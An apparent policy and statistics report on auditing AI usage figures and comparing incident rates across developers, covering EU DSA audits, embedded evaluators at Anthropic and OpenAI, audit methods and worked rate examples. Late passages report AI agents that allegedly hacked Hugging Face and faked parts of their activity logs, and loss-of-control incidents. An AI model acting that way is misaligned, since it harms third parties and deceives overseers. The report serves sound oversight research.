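Article 37 of the DSA already requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under Chapter III, which include publishing their number of EU users. The auditor must not have provided related non-audit services to the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. ChatGPT's additional duties begin at the end of December 2026, so its first audit should be due about a year later.

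Without waiting for the audit, the Commission can ask any online platform or search engine to explain and substantiate its user count (Article 24(3)) and can order a designated service to open its databases (Article 72). For ChatGPT's search users in the EU, the law therefore provides for measures ranging from a published user count to direct database access. It provides nothing comparable for ChatGPT's worldwide users, Claude's API customers or agents that OpenAI runs internally.

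### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a voluntary commitment on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes the evaluators as outside specialists who work within the company with access "comparable to an employee's".

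The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. It also doesn't define who may assess developers or what independence requires. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore both keep the commitment through assessments of very different rigour.

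Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls work, so a company could fully comply without letting anyone check a usage figure. Most outside evaluation of AI has had a similar focus. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety capabilities and mitigations.

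Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in mid-October the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are much better than those of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text (METR, 2026).

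The METR team could probably count internal agent-hours, but it is not allowed to access customer data. It is unclear whether that rules out counts of customers' requests alone. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its computing power as a trade secret, so the team might see a compute figure but be unable to publish it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies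 they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most promising for measuring exposure is the agreement with METR, which will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will be able to sample records of the model's attempts at tasks, along with the monitoring records. If it publishes both the number of attempts it searched and the number in which the model misbehaved, readers will be able to calculate a rate from two counts of the same activity. Almost no public source now provides both counts.

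The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, evaluators can't see the company's Slack messages, and nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If an employee told an evaluator that a usage total included idle agents, Apollo would therefore need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as usage records, to publish this.

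Some security professionals doubt that such small teams can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about the whole company, but counting agent-hours is a much smaller task than judging whether a model is safe.

Comparing developers requires one written set of definitions, which these arrangements do not provide. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If different teams audit different companies without shared definitions, each team could correctly confirm its company's number even though the companies count different things.

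### What an auditor would do

An audit of usage would borrow much from financial auditing, where auditors distinguish overstatement (recording something that did not happen) from omission. An auditor of an incident rate would check the denominator for invented use and the numerator for missing incidents.

An auditor can compare a developer's token logs with its invoices. Suppose a developer claims that API customers used 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, but it invoiced them for $200 million at an average price of $2.50 per million tokens, which corresponds to 80 trillion. The auditor would ask about the other 20 trillion. Free trials, discounts or the developer's own test traffic could explain them. Invoiced amounts are harder to inflate than logs because customers dispute bills that are too high. This check does not work for free users or flat-rate subscribers.

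An auditor can check a developer's log for false sessions by drawing sessions at random and tracing each one to other evidence, such as a payment, a network record or a record of the hardware that ran it. If 300 sessions all prove genuine, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logged sessions are false. A sample this small is enough to check the denominator of an incident rate, where an error of 1% hardly matters, but it is far too small to find unreported incidents, which may occur once in millions of sessions.

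An auditor can check a developer's count of active users by recalculating one week's total from the raw records, using the developer's published definition. A more direct test is to create accounts and see which ones the system counts. One account might only open the app, another might send a message from two devices, and a third might belong to an automated program. If all three add to the total, and the second adds two, the total is not a count of people who used the model.

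Internal use can distort an incident rate in either direction. Customers' rate looks too low if the developer adds its own test queries to the customer total, and too high if it leaves out its research agents' use but reports their incidents. To find internal use, an auditor could start with the hardware records. Suppose they show 1 million chip-hours, with 600,000 for customers, 250,000 for training and 50,000 idle. The remaining 100,000 are probably internal use, and the auditor would ask which team used them and whether anyone searched that use for incidents.

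Surveying staff is a poor substitute for these records. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey on model use inside the company provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

### Counting without reading conversations

An auditor can check most of the six measures using only the time of each request, its length and an account number, without reading what users wrote. But even these details can be sensitive, and an auditor may doubt that the developer has handed over the real log. Three kinds of technique address one or both problems.

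**Signed logs.** A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. A developer could hash each log entry, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat this until one hash remained for the whole day. It would sign that hash and deposit it with a regulator. If an auditor later picked an entry at random, the developer could show that it belonged to the original log by supplying about 30 hashes, even if the log had 1 billion entries. The auditor would not see the other entries.

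The cryptography is mature, and the web's security system already uses public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates. No frontier developer appears to use them for usage totals. Such a log also shows only that nobody changed it after the deposit. A developer that sent its own model a million fake queries would still have a valid log, so the auditor would need to trace a sample of queries to real users.

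With **aggregate queries**, outsiders choose the questions, and the developer runs them on its own servers and releases only totals. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, using a tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each research group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. The tool drops any group of conversations that is too small. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

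A sample of this size is large enough to estimate common kinds of use precisely. If 1% of conversations concerned medicines, the estimate would usually be within 0.04 percentage points of the true share. But Anthropic drew the sample and reviewed the results before sharing them. It removed or redacted groups that made up about 3–4% of the conversations it reviewed, including descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. Those omissions could matter much more than sampling error to someone studying deliberate misuse.

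The pilot also excluded business and API customers, and it produced shares, not total volumes. The method could provide totals if an auditor first confirmed that the tool searched the complete log. It is the most advanced of the three for studying AI use, but no one has yet tested it as a check on a developer's honesty.

**Metering in hardware.** Electricity meters are a mature technology and can confirm how much power a data centre uses, but power is a poor guide to what the models are doing. A more informative meter would sit on the chip or its network connection, count the work, and sign the result with a key that the developer could not copy. Some current chips, including Nvidia's H100, already let an outsider verify which software is running in a protected part of the system. A trustworthy count of tokens or agent-hours would also require approved counting software on every chip and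 proof that no chips were left out. Such metering is still largely a research proposal.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers' main objection is that usage data would reveal trade secrets. A competitor that knew a company's token volume and revenue could estimate its prices and margins, and compute figures could reveal how much the company was investing in its next model. Reuters reports that judging a model's risk can require the information that companies most want to protect. The objection is reasonable for detailed data but less convincing for totals, since companies readily announce totals that are favorable to them.

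Developers could file the figures confidentially, under rules like those in California's SB 53. That law limits access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and it forbids Cal OES to include anything in its annual report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, according to Counsel Stack. A regulator with confidential totals could calculate incident rates and investigate a developer whose rate looked high. The public would still have to trust the regulator, and publishing exact rates could also reveal the totals. Anyone who knew that a developer had two incidents and a rate of 20 per billion agent-hours could calculate that its agents ran for 100 million hours.

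Reporting in bands would avoid this. A developer might state only that its agents ran for between 100 million and 200 million hours. With two incidents, the rate would be between 10 and 20 per billion hours. The lost precision is small compared with the effect of chance on a count of two. Bands would be a problem only for common incidents, where a factor of two could change the ranking of two developers. Publishing the figures six months late would also make them less useful to competitors while hardly reducing their value for safety.

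Sampling sessions raises a stronger privacy objection than counting them. The DSA shows that a regulator can check a user count without personal data, because Article 24(3) excludes such data from the information a service must supply to substantiate the count. An auditor may still need to read conversations to classify incidents, but could read only a small sample, on the developer's premises.

Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive, smaller developers will be unable to take part, leaving gaps across the market. SB 53 imposes additional duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a rule on usage audits could use the same threshold. Companies above it already keep detailed records for billing and capacity planning, so most of the extra cost would come from agreeing on common definitions and recording internal use as carefully as sales.

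## The candidates compared, with a worked example

Even an audited usage figure is a poor denominator if incidents don't rise in proportion to it. The table shows how well each of the six measures fits each type of incident, and how well outsiders can now check that measure.

| Measure | Conversation | Misuse | Agents | Theft of weights | Customers' products | Internal use | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
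| Queries | Good: each answer is a chance of harm | Poor: few requests are hostile | Poor: one message can start weeks of work | Poor: a thief need not send any | Partial: queries per decision vary | Poor: published counts leave it out | Poor: mostly company statements |
| Tokens | Partial: hidden reasoning inflates the count | Poor: attackers' share is tiny | Poor: rereading inflates the count | Poor: volume does not affect access | Partial: fits flaws in generated code | Partial: can include it, but ignores permissions | Partial: hardware sets an upper limit |
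| Active users | Good: fits harm that builds up in a person | Poor: hostile accounts are few and hidden | Poor: one user may run many agents | Poor: users cannot reach the weights | Poor: omits the customer's own users | Poor: researchers are not customers | Partial: surveys and EU user counts |
| API customers | Poor: omits the people behind each customer | Partial: fits misuse of stolen keys | Poor: a hobbyist counts as much as a bank | Poor: customers do not hold the weights | Partial: counts businesses, not their patients or loans | Poor: no customer takes part | Partial: a prospectus, where one exists |
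| Agent-hours | Poor: most chats involve no agent | Poor: most hours are legitimate | Good: if split by access | Poor: access matters, not running time | Partial: fits only products built on agents | Good: if kept apart from customers' use | Poor: outsiders see almost nothing |
| Deployed compute | Poor: efficient developers look worse | Poor: unrelated to attackers' activity | Poor: ignores what agents may do | Poor: more chips need not mean more copies | Poor: unrelated to patients or loans | Partial: research hardware shows its scale | Good for size, poor for use |

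Only four of the 36 combinations are good fits. Two of them use agent-hours, but outsiders can see almost none of that activity. Deployed compute is the easiest measure to check, but none of its combinations is a good fit.

Measures that fit a harm well tend to be hard for outsiders to check, with conversation as the main exception. The number of active users is a good measure of exposure to harm that builds up in a person, and researchers can estimate it by surveying the public, without the developer's help. A measure can also be hard to check and still fit badly. Outsiders depend on company statements for most query counts, which fit only the harm from individual answers.

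None of the six measures works well for misuse, theft of weights or failures in customers' products. Counts of misuse attempts and of access points to the weights would fit the first two better, but outsiders cannot make them. Exposure may be easier to measure for customers' products. A hospital, for example, already counts its patients, and a health authority could check the number.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company running a system often has both the most complete exposure data and an interest in the result. It cites a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. The study needed Waymo's own mileage data, which public crash databases lack. The paper does not reject such work, but it asks for transparent methods and independent replication where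 feasible.

### Twelve reports against six

Suppose two developers report for a year under a law with a low threshold for harm, like the AI Act's. Developer A mainly runs a popular chatbot, and Developer B mainly sells programming agents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reports | 12 | 6 |
| Reports per million users | 0.012 | 0.120 |
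| Reports per million agent-hours | 1.200 | 0.100 |

A's reported rate is one-tenth of B's per user but 12 times B's per agent-hour. The ranking reverses because B has 1.2 agent-hours per user and A has 0.01. This 120-fold difference accounts for the full change from one-tenth to 12 times.

Either ranking would pass a test of statistical significance, so the test would not expose the problem. If both developers had the same rate per user, the chance that B would file at least six of the 18 reports would be about one in 7,600. If both had the same rate per agent-hour, the chance that A would file at least 12 would be less than one in a million.

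Suppose the analyst reads the reports and sorts them by type. A has 11 cases of harm to chatbot users and one agent incident, while B has one case of harm to chatbot users and five agent incidents. The ranges in the next table are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance but not for missing reports.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| User harms | 11 | 1 |
| User harms per million users | 0.011 | 0.020 |
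| Range | 0.005–0.020 | 0.0005–0.111 |
| Agent incidents | 1 | 5 |
| Agent incidents per million agent-hours | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| Range | 0.003–0.557 | 0.027–0.194 |

B's rate of user harm is 1.8 times A's, and A's rate of agent incidents is 1.2 times B's. Chance could easily explain both gaps. If the rates per user were equal, B would have at least one of the 12 user harms 44% of the time. If the rates per agent-hour were equal, A would have at least one of the six agent incidents 60% of the time.

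Two equally safe developers would produce almost exactly these report counts. Together, the companies reported 12 user harms among 1,050 million users and 6 agent incidents in 70 million agent-hours. At those average rates, A would expect 12.3 reports and B 5.7.

The apparent outlier has disappeared, but that doesn't prove the developers are equally safe. B had only one user harm, so its true rate could be anywhere from about one twenty-fourth of A's to 12 times A's.

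The result also depends on how the analyst sorts each case. Suppose a chatbot harmed one of A's users by deleting their medical records while acting on their behalf. If the analyst moves that case to the agent incidents, A's agent rate doubles to 0.2 per million hours, which is 2.4 times B's.

Dividing the agent incidents further might reveal more. Suppose three of B's five agent incidents happened in internal tests that took up only 2 million of its 60 million agent-hours. B's rate would then be 1.5 per million hours in those tests and 0.034 elsewhere, a difference of more than 40 times. A's agent incidents can't be divided this way because it has only one. Each further division matches the denominator more closely to the incidents, but leaves fewer incidents in each group.

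### Where matched rates can still mislead

Self-driving has the best exposure data of any AI field, but a rate per mile can still rank companies wrongly. For years, companies testing in California had to report their test mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a vehicle left autonomous mode. Lin and colleagues explain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles treats these reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. The reports also left out some testing, including tests outside California and on private roads.

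A company that tested on quiet suburban streets could therefore have a lower rate than one that tested in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse. A and B could similarly differ in who uses their chatbots or what their agents do. A might have far more teenage users than B, or B's agents might be allowed to change live systems while A's can only read files. The matched rates in the example would not reflect either difference.

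Delays can also distort a yearly comparison. In the press reports on self-driving cars that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average reporting delay was 170 days, so a count taken in January would miss many incidents from the previous autumn. Legal deadlines for reporting are much shorter, but they usually run from discovery, so the same problem arises if one developer discovers its incidents months later than another.

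### An index for the whole industry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout and colleagues, July 2026) combines several measures into one index of incidents and another of use, to show which was growing faster. It does not estimate an absolute incident rate. The table lists the nine series it uses, with a main weakness of each.

| Series | Index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generative and frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | Incidents | Depends on press attention |
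| OpenAI's EU notices, moderation actions and child-protection reports | Incidents | Rises when OpenAI detects more |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-protection reports | Incidents | No 2023 figure for bans |
| Lawsuits over generative and frontier AI | Incidents | Covers alleged harm, mostly in the US |
| Gemini's monthly users | Use | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Use | Ignores how much each person uses it |
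| ChatGPT's daily messages | Use | No 2023 figure |
| Tokens processed across providers | Use | Reasoning and search summaries inflate it |
| Businesses' spending on model APIs | Use | Not adjusted for falling prices |

They set each series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series in each index, counting API spending twice to give business use more weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, which suggests that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023.

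To test this result, Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn. The ratio ranged from 11.2% without ChatGPT's users to 30.9% without the AI Incident Database. They then removed every pair of the nine series. Altogether, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 variants.

The one exception matters for comparing developers. When Trout and colleagues removed both the public incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only the two companies' own disclosures, the incident index rose to 145.8. They reasonably attribute this largely to missing data for 2023, but it means that the developers' own records cannot be used to confirm the decline over the full period. The other 44 variants are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same nine series and share many of the same faults.

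The range from 11.2% to 30.9% is also wider than a plain average allows. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise an average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but the appendix gives 5.94. Removing ChatGPT's users could raise the usage index to about 24 at most, but the appendix gives 33.58. The researchers needed some way to include series with no 2023 figure, which may partly explain the differences. With plain averages, the ratio would stay between about 13% (without OpenAI's disclosures) and 26%, so it would still fall steeply.

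The choice of series matters much more when the ratio uses only one pair. The last column gives each result as an average yearly fall because one pair starts a year later than the others.

| Incidents ÷ use | Starting year | 2025 ratio | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incidents ÷ API spending | 2023 | 8.7% | 71% |
| Lawsuits ÷ API spending | 2023 | 12.1% | 65% |
| Full index | 2023 | 19.6% | 56% |
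| OpenAI moderation ÷ ChatGPT messages | 2024 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The rate falls by far the least for the best-matched pair, OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT's messages. These at least come from the same company, although they differ in geographical coverage. The rate falls most when incidents that mostly involve consumers are divided by spending from businesses. API spending grew 25-fold in two years, so almost any incident series divided by it would fall steeply.

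Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index is the weaker of the two, because it mixes actual harm, prevented misuse and allegations in lawsuits. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistically significant trend. They suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine, which would make the decline look steeper than it is. But they also think that better detection and duplicate notices inflate the incident index, so the true decline could be steeper than the published one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

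Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that produced the analysis. Such a company gains if its customers and other insurers see AI as insurable. The co-authors include employees of other insurers and of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures are part of the index. However, the publication is not simply advertising, since it also warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure and that the worst incidents are getting more severe.

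The index covers the industry as a whole, so it cannot show whether one developer is safer than another. Its most plausible finding is that use grew faster than recorded incidents between 2023 and 2025, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### What a year without reports can show

A safe year and a lucky one can both leave a developer with no reports. If reports arise independently and a developer files μ of them in an average year, the chance that it files none in a given year is:

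P(no reports) = e^(−μ)

| Expected reports per year (μ) | Chance of none in a year | Years of silence before it is surprising at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 6 |
| 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 |

Having no reports from a developer is surprising at the 5% level only when an analyst would have expected about three. If the developer's true average is one report every ten years, it takes 30 years for the expected number to reach three.

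Press reports of self-driving car incidents fit the formula closely. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents over 128 months, or 0.59 a month. At that rate, about 56% of months should have had no incidents, and 57% had none. But many of those months reflect sparse press coverage rather than an absence of collisions.

Severe events require even more exposure. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death before its record suggested a lower rate. At the US rate, the 7.14 million miles in the Waymo study would be expected to produce about 0.09 deaths, with a 91% chance of none. A study of that size can compare ordinary crashes but provides little evidence about deaths.

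Most categories in SB 53 require severe harm, which seriously limits what Californian reports can show. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, may not have qualified. A deputy director at Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) are less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They rule out the three categories that require actual harm, which leaves deception of the developer. They think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. When they wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report, published after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the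 agents deceived OpenAI but does not settle whether the catastrophic risk condition is met.

The number of lesser incidents may be much larger. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss-of-control incident is not necessarily a successful attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

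Suppose that OpenAI did have 80 such incidents and that one in 100 met the definition in SB 53. The expected number of reports would be 0.8, and the chance of none would be 45%. An absence of reports would be surprising only if more than about one incident in 27 met the definition. A company could therefore have dozens of loss-of-control incidents without making any reports to the state.

The calculation assumes that developers file every report they owe. If they filed only half, a lack of reports would become surprising at six expected reportable incidents, not three. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

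Similar laws in other states will add little evidence. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents exactly as California does. One qualifying event could therefore lead to reports in all three states, and three empty registers would mostly reflect the absence of the same events.

A lower reporting threshold would make the counts more informative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must still ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. With more reports, analysts could estimate rates sooner, though the counts would also depend more on how each developer interprets "loss of control".

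Exposure data are useful even when there are no incidents, because they determine how high an incident rate a clean record can rule out. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is then about 3 divided by the exposure. If A and B had both gone a year without an agent incident, the limit would be 0.3 per million agent-hours for A and 0.05 for B. B's limit would be lower only because its agents ran for six times as many hours.

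### Separate rates, a composite or ranges

Analysts could compare A and B by combining users and agent-hours into one denominator. A has 95% of the two companies' users and 14% of their agent-hours, so the result depends on how much weight each measure gets.

| Weight on users | Weight on agent-hours | Reports per unit of combined exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | B's rate is 1.9 times A's |
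| 65% | 35% | About equal |
| 50% | 50% | A's rate is 1.7 times B's |

An analyst must sort the incidents to find defensible weights for a composite. In the example, two-thirds of the reports concern user harms, so users should have about two-thirds of the weight. Once the incidents are sorted, separate rates are just as easy to calculate and more informative. A composite makes more sense for an industry-wide trend, where no single series is good enough and combining several may cancel some of their errors.

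Publishing rates for several denominators side by side avoids the need for weights, but it lets each developer cite the rate that favors it. Developer A would advertise its rate per user, and Developer B its rate per agent-hour. A regulator could prevent this by deciding in advance which denominator applies to each type of incident.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a simple way to write down such a decision. Their template has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For the example, the two questions could be:

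- Among people who use the chatbot, how many suffer serious harm in conversation with it per year?
- Among hours in which an agent is running, how many include an action beyond the agent's authority per year?

The second question still leaves open how to count an incident that lasts several hours. A regulator would need to add that related actions count once.

Lin and colleagues propose a fuller "evaluation contract". Before comparing systems, the evaluator would specify the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data are generated and what the system is being compared with. They present this as a perspective, not a tested method, and it cannot supply data that developers do not collect. But it would require an analyst to say whether A's and B's agents have similar permissions before ranking them.

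Separate rates also need ranges, because a figure such as 0.083 looks more precise than it is. Suppose the agent-hours could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and each developer reports between half and all of its agent incidents. If every error shifted the rate in the same direction, B's true rate could be from about 0.02 to 0.6 per million agent-hours, and A's from about 0.002 to 1.7. These ranges are deliberately cautious, because the errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction.

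B's range spans a factor of about 30 and could still rule out some claims, such as a rate of one incident per million hours. A's range spans a factor of about 1,000. An analyst following Mengesha and colleagues' rule against estimates that span more than a factor of 100 would publish a range for B but not for A.
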